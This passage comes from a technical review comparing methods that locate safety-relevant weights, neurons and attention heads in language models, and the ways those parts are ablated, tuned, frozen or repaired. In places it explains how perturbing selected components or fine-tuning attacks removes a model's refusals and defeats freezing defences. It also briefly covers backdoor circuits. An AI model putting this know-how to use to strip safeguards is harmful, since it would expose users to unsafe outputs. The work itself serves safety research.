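The approximation also implies that noise should make a model safer as often as less safe, because the average change is zero. But the ASR of the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B, which started at 55 per cent and could have fallen a long way, rose at all five shares of weights. The noise was therefore probably too large for the straight-line approximation behind ESI. ESI may still pick out important weights, but its derivation does not fully explain why disturbing them raises the ASR.

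#### How the rivals were run

Qi and colleagues don't describe using utility subtraction with SNIP or Wanda, although Wei and colleagues had found it necessary for separating safety from general ability. They also don't specify whether they ranked weights within rows, as Wei and colleagues did, or across the whole model. Without subtraction, adding noise to the weights SNIP ranked highest may have damaged the model's ability to write at all. A model damaged this way would score poorly under the strict judge, so a low ASR for a competing method could mean that the noise did either too little damage or too much. Scores on ordinary benchmarks would distinguish the two cases, but there are none for the noisy models.

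SafeNeuron was also at a disadvantage because it selects whole rows or columns, so its 1 per cent budget includes every weight in them, important or not, while ESI can select just the highest-scoring weights from each. Summing ESI scores over each row and perturbing whole rows would have compared the two methods on the same unit.

The random control is also weak because it drew weights from the whole model, while ESI's choices in ordinary models are concentrated in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. The value matrices of Llama-3-8B hold about 1.7 per cent of its weights. If half of ESI's top 1 per cent were in them, noise would affect about 30 per cent of value weights, compared with 1 per cent under random selection. A control that drew as many random weights from each matrix as ESI did would show how much of the effect comes from choosing the right matrices.

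ESI differs from GMT in that it multiplies by $\sigma$ and uses the gradient of a judge's safety rating instead of the gradient of a loss on refusals. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Results on the pretrained Qwen model suggest that the rating matters a good deal, because all the methods based on refusals had almost no effect there, and a model without safety training has few refusals to measure.

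### Removing the least and the most important rows

Eswar and colleagues tested scoring methods in a way that does not depend on safety at first. They scored every row of every attention and MLP matrix and pooled all the rows in one ranking. Then they zeroed the lowest-ranked 30 per cent and measured perplexity on ordinary text. In a separate run, they zeroed the highest-ranked 30 per cent. A good score should do little damage in the first run and a lot in the second. The *validity gap* is the difference:

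$$\mathrm{Gap}=\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{most important removed}}-\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{least important removed}}$$

The comparison covers seven ways of ranking rows, called selectors. Four are simple: random order, the average size of a row's weights (magnitude), a version of Wanda summed over each row, and the average size of a row's output (mean activation). The other three trace the model's prediction back to its parts. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over 16 steps between a zero baseline and the real value. Consensus-2 averages the ranks from LRP and integrated gradients.

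To measure stability, the researchers ranked the rows using 8 text samples and again using 128, and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67 per cent on eight benchmarks when intact, were:

| Selector | Stability | Perplexity, least important removed | Perplexity, most important removed | Accuracy, least important removed (%) |
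|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 762,000 | 645,000 | 31.6 |
| Magnitude | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,000 | 976,000 | 28.5 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 140,000 | 931,000 | 29.9 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2 |

Mean activation and Wanda each ranked rows almost the same way with 8 samples as with 128, but removing the rows they ranked least important destroyed the model. LRP was the least stable and had the largest gap. Eswar and colleagues conclude that a ranking's stability is not evidence that it is valid, and the results on Qwen3-8B support this.

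A selection can also change without losing its effect. When the researchers used text from a different collection, the 30 per cent of rows that LRP ranked lowest had an IoU of only 0.65 with the original selection, but removing them gave a similar perplexity, 732 instead of 830.

#### What the validity gap hides

The conclusion about stability is sound, but the gap is a poor way to rank the better selectors. A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Perplexities of 1.4 million and 8.3 million are both worse than that, and the difference between them reflects how confidently wrong the models' predictions are. LRP's large gap comes almost entirely from this difference. Dividing the two perplexities behind each gap, instead of subtracting them, puts Consensus-2 first, integrated gradients second and LRP third. On Qwen3-8B,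 simple magnitude has a larger gap than any of the attribution methods, although removing the rows it ranks least important ruins the model.

Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is easier to interpret. Removing the 30 per cent of rows that LRP ranked lowest left Llama-3.1-8B no more accurate than removing rows at random. With 10 per cent of rows removed, accuracy was 58 per cent using integrated gradients, 33 per cent using LRP and 31 per cent using random selection.

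A layer-matched control further weakens the case for LRP. From each layer, the researchers removed as many randomly chosen rows as LRP had ranked least important there. Perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 from removing the rows LRP chose, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. In this test, LRP's advantage over random selection came from choosing the right layers, and its choice of rows within them did not help. For integrated gradients, the control gave a perplexity of 1,301, far above the 98 from removing the rows the method chose, so its choice of rows mattered.

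Pooling all rows in one ranking also put Wanda and magnitude at a disadvantage. Wanda is meant to compare weights within a row, where all the scores concern the same output. Across layers, changes of the same size can have very different effects. Pooling may partly explain why Wanda was among the worst selectors here, although it came close to SNIP in the noise test.

#### Making models refuse

In a second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal makes a chat model refuse more. They scored rows on 64 pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts in each of five categories: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal. Removing the rows chosen by LRP, integrated gradients or Consensus-2 made Llama-3.1-8B refuse most hate and crime prompts. For LRP, they compared the result with layer-matched random rows:

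| Category | Refusals, LRP rows removed (%) | Refusals, random rows removed (%) | Difference (points) | School mathematics accuracy (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4 | 27.4 | 54 | 29 | 78 |
| Crime | 92.6 | 26.4 | 66 | 19 | 88 |
| Adult | 49.8 | 4.3 | 46 | 23 | 68 |
| Medical | 76.8 | 0.3 | 77 | 0 | 62 |
| Legal | 56.0 | 0.5 | 56 | 0 | 68 |

The last two columns show the side effects of removing LRP's rows. Before the edit, the model solved 51 per cent of the mathematics problems and refused about 30 per cent of harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

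The differences are large enough to show that LRP found particular rows, not just the right layers. But the largest difference, for medical prompts, comes from a badly damaged model. It solved no mathematics problems, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 68 to 23 per cent, about the same as guessing. The results for hate, crime and adult content are better evidence, although those edits also lowered the model's mathematics score by between two fifths and two thirds.

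The 54-point difference from the control in the table is also larger than the rise in refusals over the intact model. The intact model refused about 49 per cent of hate prompts, and about 21 of the 54 points come from the control refusing fewer than that.

Mean activation lowered refusals of hate prompts from 49 to 12 per cent, whereas the test required raising them. This is partly because the test measures how well a method finds rows that suppress refusal, and mean activation has no sign, so it cannot distinguish these from rows that support refusal. It might have done rather well in a test of which rows refusals depend on. The researchers did not include Wanda or magnitude in the refusal test, so it did not cover the most stable selector.

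#### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and integrated gradients could both be used to make models refuse, but they selected mostly different rows. The top 1 per cent of rows from each method had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.03 to 0.06 in every model and category, compared with 0.005 expected by chance. Because the two sets are the same size, this means that 6 to 11 per cent of each method's top rows were also in the other's, though Eswar and colleagues describe the overlap as 3 to 6 shared rows in every 100.

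They conclude that refusal lies in a redundant subspace, where many different sets of rows are enough. This result doesn't require any rows to act as backups for others, although "redundant" may suggest that they do. Suppose 1,000 rows each add 0.01 to a model's tendency to comply, and the model complies only when the total is above 9. Removing any 100 rows brings the total down to 9 and makes the model refuse. Two methods could choose entirely different sets of 100 and both succeed, though every row contributes equally and none replaces another. Removing both sets together and checking whether the combined effect on the refusal measure equals the sum of the separate effects would help distinguish this from a system with backups.

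The result makes it hard to say which method found the right rows. Both lists pass the same test, so low overlap with one of them is not evidence that a third method has failed.

#### Clusters of harm categories

The rows LRP selected overlapped much more between some categories of harm than others. On Qwen3-8B, the top rows for hate and crime had an IoU of 0.445, and those for medical and legal prompts had an IoU of 0.287. No pair with one category from each group exceeded 0.13. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same two groups, but more weakly.

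Eswar and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is organised by type of harm. The clusters could instead reflect how often the model already refuses each kind of prompt. The intact Qwen3-8B refused 65 per cent of the hate prompts and 36 per cent of the crime prompts, but only 4 per cent of the medical ones and 1 per cent of the legal ones, so the second cluster may consist of requests that the model handles as ordinary questions. The researchers predict that one set of rows chosen using hate and crime prompts together would raise refusals in both categories, but they leave the test to future work.

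The rows identified depended more on the method than on whether the prompts concerned hate or crime. On Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and its rows for crime had an IoU of 0.445, while LRP's and integrated gradients' rows for the same hate prompts had an IoU of 0.049.

#### A different winner in different models

Neither attribution method was best everywhere. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each edited model refused, with LRP first and integrated gradients second:

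| Model | Hate | Crime | Adult | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75 / 92 | 69 / 88 | 41 / 81 | 59 / 52 | 20 / 46 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80 / 94 | 81 / 98 | 41 / 77 | 51 / 72 | 33 / 62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 / 84 | 91 / 84 | 49 / 54 | 74 / 58 | 48 / 54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 / 91 | 97 / 91 | 88 / 95 | 67 / 66 | 50 / 55 |

Integrated gradients won nine of ten comparisons on the two small models, often by a wide margin. On the two larger models, the wins were split between methods, and several differences were within sampling error. Eswar and colleagues attribute the change to architecture, but model size explains it at least as well, since three of the four models are Llamas and the results differ between the small and large models.

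Which method does best can also depend on whether refusing harmless prompts counts as an error. On crime prompts in Qwen3-8B, LRP raised refusals to 97 per cent, but the model then refused practically all the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, up from 60 per cent. Integrated gradients raised refusals to 91 per cent on the crime prompts and 87 per cent on the harmless ones. Both edits seem to have made the model refuse anything alarming, and LRP's had the stronger effect.

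### Perturbation probing and gradient scores

Liu and colleagues compared perturbation probing with three gradient scores: the plain gradient, the gradient times the activation, and integrated gradients. In six models, they switched off the 10 or 50 MLP neurons that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the refusal gap, which is the difference between the scores of refusal and compliance words. A larger fall in the gap means the neurons mattered more to how a refusal begins.

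| Model | Best gradient score, 10 neurons (%) | Perturbation probing, 10 neurons (%) | Best gradient score, 50 neurons (%) | Perturbation probing, 50 neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1 | +4.5 | −31.6 | −29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7 | −56.2 | −51.7 | −61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5 | −26.4 | −63.0 | −56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5 | −50.7 | −64.1 | −58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −18.7 | +3.6 | −49.4 | −33.7 |
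| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.2 | −10.7 | −43.4 | −30.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbation probing works better on Qwen and gradient scores work better on Llama. The conclusion about Llama fits the table, although it rests on two models. The evidence for the Qwen conclusion is weaker. With 50 neurons, perturbation probing clearly won only on Qwen3-4B, the model that the researchers studied in most detail and used to settle on 50 neurons. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was slightly ahead with 10 neurons and behind with 50.

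The comparison favors the gradient methods because it uses the best of three gradient scores for each model but only one score for perturbation probing. This doesn't explain the result, because integrated gradients alone would still have beaten perturbation probing with 50 neurons on both Llama models and the two larger Qwen2.5 models.

As with the noise test, the intervention resembles one side's assumption. Setting neuron $n$ to zero changes the refusal gap $F$ by roughly

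$$\Delta F\approx-\,a_n\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_n}$$

which is the gradient times the activation, apart from the sign. Perturbation probing instead estimates how much the neuron's direct contribution changes with the prompt and, unlike a gradient, leaves out the effect of later layers. This could explain the results on Llama, where the additivity assumption behind perturbation probing held less well.

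Gradient rankings can mix neurons that support refusal with neurons that oppose it. In Qwen3.5-2B, switching off the top 10 neurons by plain gradient increased the refusal gap by 32 per cent, whereas switching off the top 50 reduced it by 32 per cent. This criticism is better supported than another explanation from Liu and colleagues, that gradient scores find neurons important to any output while their method finds neurons specific to the task, because a gradient of the refusal gap is itself specific to refusal. Perturbation probing also mixed the two kinds of neuron in two models, though less severely.

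A win on this outcome measure has limited meaning, because the 50 neurons behind the clearest win, in Qwen3-4B, mainly affect how the model words its refusals. Perturbation probing still has a practical advantage not shown in the table, because it needs no backward pass. The researchers estimate that a 72-billion-parameter model would need two graphics processors for perturbation probing and at least 11 for integrated gradients.

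### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison would give every method the same prompts, the same unit of selection and the same number of weights to change. If one method selects weights and another selects rows, researchers can add up the weight scores within each row and compare rows. They should run each method both with common rules for combining prompts and subtracting the utility region and with its own published rules, because the common rules may remove the step that made the method work. If the two sets of rules give different results, the choice of rules matters as much as the choice of score.

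Two methods can change the same number of weights but damage a model's general ability by different amounts. Researchers could therefore change more and more components with each method and compare the ASR once each model has lost, say, two points of accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. A method that reaches an ASR of 60 per cent at that point has separated safety from general ability better than one that reaches 30 per cent, even if it changed more weights. When the aim is to add refusals, researchers should measure over-refusal as a side effect instead of the ASR.

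A comparison should use several interventions, because each score predicts the effect of a particular change. Zeroing weights, adding noise of equal size and adding noise in proportion to each weight would favour different scores, so a method that won under all three would have much stronger evidence behind it. Every method and control should get the same tuning effort, on prompts not used in the final test. One judge of harmful content should rate all the replies, and humans should check its ratings of replies from altered models. Random controls should match the real selection within each matrix, and a second control should use components that score equally highly on harmless text.

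Results from two Llama models are too few to establish which method works better on Llama models in general. If two methods were equally good, the same one would still win on both models half the time, but it would win on all of six independent models only about 3 per cent of the time. Separating the effect of model family from the effect of size would also require testing several sizes from each family.

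## Evidence from freezing, tuning and repairing the selected parts

Ablation tests whether a finished model depends on a set of components. Developers usually want to know whether training those components makes a model safer, whether freezing them keeps it safe during later fine-tuning, or whether restoring them afterwards repairs the damage. The answers often differ from what ablation would suggest.

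### Training only the selected parts

Yiran Zhao and colleagues used a method they call *SN-Tune* to train only the neurons that SafeNeuron had selected, by setting every other gradient to zero. They trained each model on one pass through 50 documents in which harmful questions are refused. The average attack success rate (ASR) over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak fell from 65.5 to 2.0 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 70.8 to 4.5 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and from 93.5 to 3.0 in Vicuna-13B. Accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks rose slightly, so the models had not simply started refusing everything. However, circuit breakers, a method that doesn't locate safety neurons first, did nearly as well on the same models, with ASRs of 3.0, 10.0 and 5.3 per cent.

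The result depends on stopping early. Training the pretrained Llama-2-7B for ten passes instead of one reduced both the ASR and accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks to zero, the same scores a model that refuses every request would get.

The effect is also surprisingly large for so little training. The learning rate was one millionth, and common optimisers such as Adam move a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 50 steps would change a weight by about 0.00005. A typical weight in a model of this size is around 0.02. Many tiny changes can add up, but two other teams got weaker results from SN-Tune. Qi and colleagues used it on the pretrained Llama-3-8B, and the ASR fell from 41.2 to 17.0 per cent. When Behrouzi and colleagues tested it with jailbreak prompts on ten chat models, the average ASR rose from 44.5 to 50.4 per cent according to one judge and fell from 17.0 to 11.2 per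 cent according to another.

#### Tuning the weights with the highest ESI scores

*Safety Enhancement Tuning*, by Qi and colleagues, trains the 1 per cent of weights with the highest Expected Safety Impact (ESI) for 100 steps. The researchers tested it on three pretrained models without safety training, using 800 training examples. These are the ASRs on HarmBench after training on harmful questions paired with refusals:

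| What they trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 55.1 | 41.2 |
| Random 1% of weights | 61.2 | 46.2 | 32.7 |
| LoRA matrices | 31.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |
| SafeNeuron's top 1% | 29.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| ESI's top 1% | 7.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| All weights | 6.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Training 1 per cent of the weights was therefore almost as effective as training all of them. It also did less harm to general ability. In a test on chat models, training all the weights lowered Llama 3's mathematics score considerably, while training ESI's selection barely changed it. The paper gives both 5.2 and 9.1 per cent for Llama 3 in what appears to be the same experiment, but the methods rank the same with either figure.

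#### Sharing one update among several neurons

*NeST* reduces the number of trained values further. Behrouzi and colleagues group the selected neurons in each layer by how they respond to different prompts, and every neuron in a group receives the same update. If $w_i$ is the vector of weights for neuron $i$ and $c(i)$ is its group, the new weights are

$$w_i'=w_i+u_{c(i)}$$

and training changes only the shared vectors $u$. This came to 0.4 million trained values on average, compared with 7.6 billion when training the whole model.

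NeST lowered the average ASR on 1,000 jailbreak prompts from 44.5 to 1.1 per cent across ten text models, compared with 1.0 per cent for training the whole model and 7.6 per cent for a small LoRA update. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, NeST and LoRA had similar rates (3.9 and 4.4 per cent). The average score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 60.9 to 57.2. The models refused only 0.9 per cent of harmless prompts, but these prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples. They are a much easier test than harmless questions that sound dangerous.

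Loosening the threshold for selecting neurons lowered the attack success rate from 3.7 to 0.5 per cent, and giving every selected neuron its own update lowered it from 1.1 to 0.3 per cent. Both changes let training change the model in more ways, which could help whichever neurons were selected. The main comparisons don't include random neurons grouped and trained in the same way, so they can't separate the benefit of choosing the right neurons from the benefit of the training data.

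### Training random neurons instead

Shi and colleagues included this control. They worked with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text, and trained either their selected safety neurons or an equal share of layer-matched random ones. They also switched off both kinds of neuron, so their ablation and training results can be compared directly. The table gives the average ASR over ten languages:

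| Treatment | Harm mainly in the image (%) | Harm mainly in the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 19.6 |
| Random neurons switched off | 26.1 | 20.7 |
| Safety neurons switched off | 51.2 | 58.4 |
| Random neurons trained | 7.7 | 7.3 |
| Safety neurons trained | 6.2 | 5.5 |

Ablating the safety neurons had clearly different effects from ablating random ones. But compared with training the safety neurons, training random neurons achieved 94 per cent of the improvement for images and 87 per cent for text. This control suggests that other neurons can replace the safety neurons fairly well as targets for training, although the researchers call the safety neurons "irreplaceable". Their remaining advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 points may be real, but another random selection or training run could plausibly change the result by that much.

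The two tests probably disagree because the effect of ablation depends on what the model already uses, whereas training adds something new. Jungseob Lee and colleagues found with probes that even pretrained models represent much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Training only has to connect that difference to a refusal, and many parts of the model may be able to make the connection.

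#### Why a high gradient gives a head start

Random selection did much worse in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. One reason may be that the comparison rewards speed. In simple gradient descent with a step size of $\eta$, one step changes the training loss $L$ by about

$$\Delta L\approx-\eta\sum_{i\in T}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the set of weights being trained. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.3 and all the others have gradients of 0.1. Training the first two lowers the loss by $0.18\eta$ per step, while training any two of the others lowers it by $0.02\eta$. The others would need about nine times as many steps to catch up, assuming that the gradients stayed roughly the same.

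ESI favours weights with a large effect on judged safety, which probably also have large gradients when the training data consists of refusals. Training them should therefore improve safety quickly, whether or not the model used them for safety before. Qi and colleagues stopped after 100 steps and spread the randomly chosen weights over the whole model. Shi and colleagues trained whole neurons, used a learning rate 30 times higher, and matched the random neurons by layer. To test whether safety is located in the selected weights, an experiment should draw the random weights from the same matrices, find the best learning rate for each set, and train both sets until they stop improving.

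Fast learning is useful to a developer with little computing time, but it isn't evidence that the model's existing refusals depend on those weights.

Yiran Zhao and colleagues applied SN-Tune to three pretrained models that initially answered 99 to 100 per cent of harmful requests. SN-Tune lowered this to between 5 and 14 per cent. Since the models had almost never refused before, the tuning must have created the refusal behaviour rather than strengthened an existing mechanism.

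### Protecting safety during later training

*RSN-Tune*, also by Yiran Zhao and colleagues, aims to keep a model safe when developers later fine-tune it for another task. It works like SN-Tune but leaves out safety neurons that are also foundation neurons, because the researchers expected later training to change those the most.

They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured the ASR on harmful prompts:

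| Preparation before mathematics training | Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 79 |
| SN-Tune | 38 | 72 |
| RSN-Tune | 26 | 41 |

The original models had attack success rates of 0 and 36 per cent before the mathematics training. All three versions learned roughly the same amount of mathematics.

SN-Tune gave almost no protection. It had cut Mistral's ASR on plain harmful requests to zero, but the ASR rose to 72 per cent after the mathematics training. RSN-Tune did better, as the researchers expected. Training an equal number of random neurons outside the foundation set would show whether the safety neurons contributed anything or whether avoiding foundation neurons was enough. RSN-Tune freezes nothing during the mathematics training, so its success isn't evidence for freezing.

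#### Training only the weights that matter least

Qi and colleagues did test freezing, in a method called *Safety Preserving Adaptation*. They describe it as freezing the safety-critical weights and training the rest. In the experiments, however, they trained only the 10 per cent of weights with the lowest ESI scores and froze the other 90 per cent. They compared this with training a random 10 per cent. After training on GSM8K, the ASRs on HarmBench were:

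| Weights trained | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 32.0 | 13.0 |
| Random 10% | 26.1 | 43.4 | 23.7 |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 15.6 | 32.6 | 13.1 |

Training the random weights and training the low-scoring weights improved mathematics accuracy about equally. In Llama 3, for example, accuracy rose from 71.1 per cent to 77.8 per cent with random weights and to 78.0 per cent with low-scoring ones. Results for news classification and medical questions were similar. In every test, training the low-scoring weights raised the attack success rate by no more than 1.1 points on HarmBench and 2.0 points on WildJailbreak.

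This is probably the best evidence that a safety score can be useful in training. Both groups trained the same number of weights and learned the new task, but only one lost much safety. The result doesn't show that a small safety region is worth freezing, because the method also froze many weights with middling scores. Testing that would require freezing the top 1 per cent of weights by ESI score, training the other 99 per cent, and comparing the result with freezing a random 1 per cent.

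RSN-Tune, a third method in the same experiment, gives some evidence against SafeNeuron. Qi and colleagues say it uses the new task to train the safety neurons outside the foundation set and freezes everything else, whereas Yiran Zhao and colleagues trained those neurons on refusals before the new task. If Qi and colleagues' description is accurate, the comparison used mathematics to train the neurons that SafeNeuron links to safety. Llama 3's ASR rose to 24.6 per cent, slightly less than with random weights. If refusals depended especially on those neurons, it should have risen more.

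#### SafeSeek and safety layers

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on conversations meant to make them more helpful, using the circuits that SafeSeek had found. The share of AdvBench prompts that received harmless replies fell from 94.5 to 93.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 100 to 99.2 per cent in Qwen3-8B. With ordinary LoRA training, the final figures were 89.8 and 97.6 per cent. The abstract reports "96.5% safety retention", which matches the average of the two final scores with SafeSeek, but each model kept about 99 per cent of its original score.

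It is unclear which part of the model they trained. According to the abstract, they excluded the safety circuit from training, but according to the description of the method, they trained only the circuit and froze the rest. If they excluded the circuit, the result supports freezing it. If they trained it, refusals survived changes to the same components whose removal had ended nearly all refusals, which would mean that ablation is a poor guide to which parts a developer should leave alone. In either case, a control that trained the same number of random components would show whether the circuit mattered, since training fewer weights may be enough to reduce the damage.

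Shen Li and colleagues' method, Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, freezes the safety layers entirely and trains the others. They reported that it preserved much more safety than training the whole model and had little effect on performance in the new task. The natural control would be to freeze the same number of consecutive layers elsewhere in the model. If that protected safety just as well, Zongmin Li and colleagues' failure to reproduce the exact boundaries of the safety layers would hardly matter.

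### Why freezing can fail

Wei and colleagues froze the safety-critical parts of Llama-2-7B-chat and found that fine-tuning attacks (training intended to remove a model's refusals) still made the model unsafe.

The purpose of the training probably explains much of the conflict with the other results. As in the derivation of ESI, the total change in safety is roughly the sum of the effects of the individual weights, but here the sum includes only the unfrozen weights.

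Training on mathematics does not target safety, so many of the safety effects of changing these weights should cancel out, whereas an attack pushes nearly all of the weights in the same harmful direction.

If a million weights each have an effect of size $c$, the total will typically be about $1{,}000c$ when the signs are random, but $1{,}000{,}000c$ when they are all the same. Freezing the most important weights can therefore prevent most accidental damage, yet leave plenty of less important ones for an attacker to use. The gap will usually be smaller in practice, because real mathematics training can also teach the model to answer every question, so its effects on safety are not random.

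The share of the model that is frozen matters too. Safety Preserving Adaptation left free only the 10 per cent of weights with the smallest effects. Wei and colleagues left most of the model free because they were testing whether freezing a sparse region could protect it. The experiments also used different models and different scores. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to freeze the same selection at several sizes and test each size with harmless training data, a mixture of harmless and harmful data, and an attack.

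Frozen components can also stop working as intended even though their own weights stay the same. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, freezing layers 6 to 12 still allows training to change the input they receive from the first five layers and how the later layers respond to their output. A frozen detector of harmful requests is of little use if the later layers stop responding to it.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* gives a more general reason for doubt. The researchers found no subspace that served safety alone, so they concluded that defences based on protecting such a subspace have fundamental limits. If learning a new task requires changes along the same directions as refusing, a developer can't block those changes without also limiting what the model learns. This is consistent with the results of Qi and colleagues, because they needed only enough low-impact weights to learn three fairly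 simple tasks. A harder task might need more weights, including some that affect safety.

### Repairing a model afterwards

A developer can also repair a model's safety after fine-tuning has weakened it. NLSR does this by copying selected entries from its safer reference, but only where the fine-tuned update differs markedly from that reference. Yi and colleagues reported that this made fine-tuned models considerably safer on several tasks while mostly preserving accuracy, and that the repair needed no further training.

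Copying is a better test of location than retraining, because it doesn't give the model new examples to learn from. But the reference model is safer than the original model, so copying almost any entries from it might help. A control would copy the same number of random entries from the same layers. On Mistral, the regions NLSR finds with different datasets overlap little, so another test would be to repair the same damaged model with each region in turn. If regions that share few entries work equally well, the choice of entries is not very important.

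Behrouzi and colleagues used NeST to repair ten models that had been adapted to purposes such as Russian, medicine and finance.

They reused the neurons and groups from each original model instead of searching again, and retrained only the shared updates. The average ASR had risen from 44.5 per cent in the original models to 53.8 in the adapted ones, and the repair lowered it to 0.8. Avoiding a new search is a practical advantage for a company that maintains many versions of one model. The repair's success is weak evidence that the damage was in those neurons, because the same training had an almost identical effect on unadapted models. Measuring how much the selected neurons changed during the adaptation, compared with other neurons, would test this directly.

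The backdoor experiments by Yu and colleagues illustrate the same problem. When the researchers used clean examples to train only the circuit responsible for a backdoor, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero in Llama 3.1 and from 98.8 per cent to zero in Qwen3-8B. Ordinary LoRA training, which did not use the circuit, also reduced the rate to zero in both models.

### Training that spreads safety over more heads

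Huang and colleagues tried to make models depend less on any particular head, the opposite of freezing a small region. They did this because they had found that jailbreak prompts weakened the combined refusal signal of the eight most important heads in Llama-2-7B-chat.

*Attention Head-level Dropout* switches off each head at random with probability $p$ during training and multiplies the output of the remaining heads by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average total the same. A refusal that requires one particular head fails on a share $p$ of the training steps, while a refusal that any one of $k$ heads can produce fails only when all of them are off, on a share $p^k$. With $p=0.1$ and $k=3$, these shares are 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent. Training therefore favours refusals that several heads can produce.

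After this training, masking the top-ranked heads did much less damage to safety. Huang and colleagues also report better resistance to several jailbreak attacks, with general ability preserved. This suggests that safety is concentrated in a few heads at least partly because of how developers train models, since the same architecture can also spread it across more heads. A list of important heads may therefore apply only to one trained version of a model.

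Spreading safety across more attention heads could make freezing a small region less useful, because more of the heads that support refusals would lie outside it. It could also make freezing less necessary, if enough of those heads still supported refusals after later training. The masking results can't show which effect is larger, because masking removes a limited number of heads, while fine-tuning can change all of them at once.
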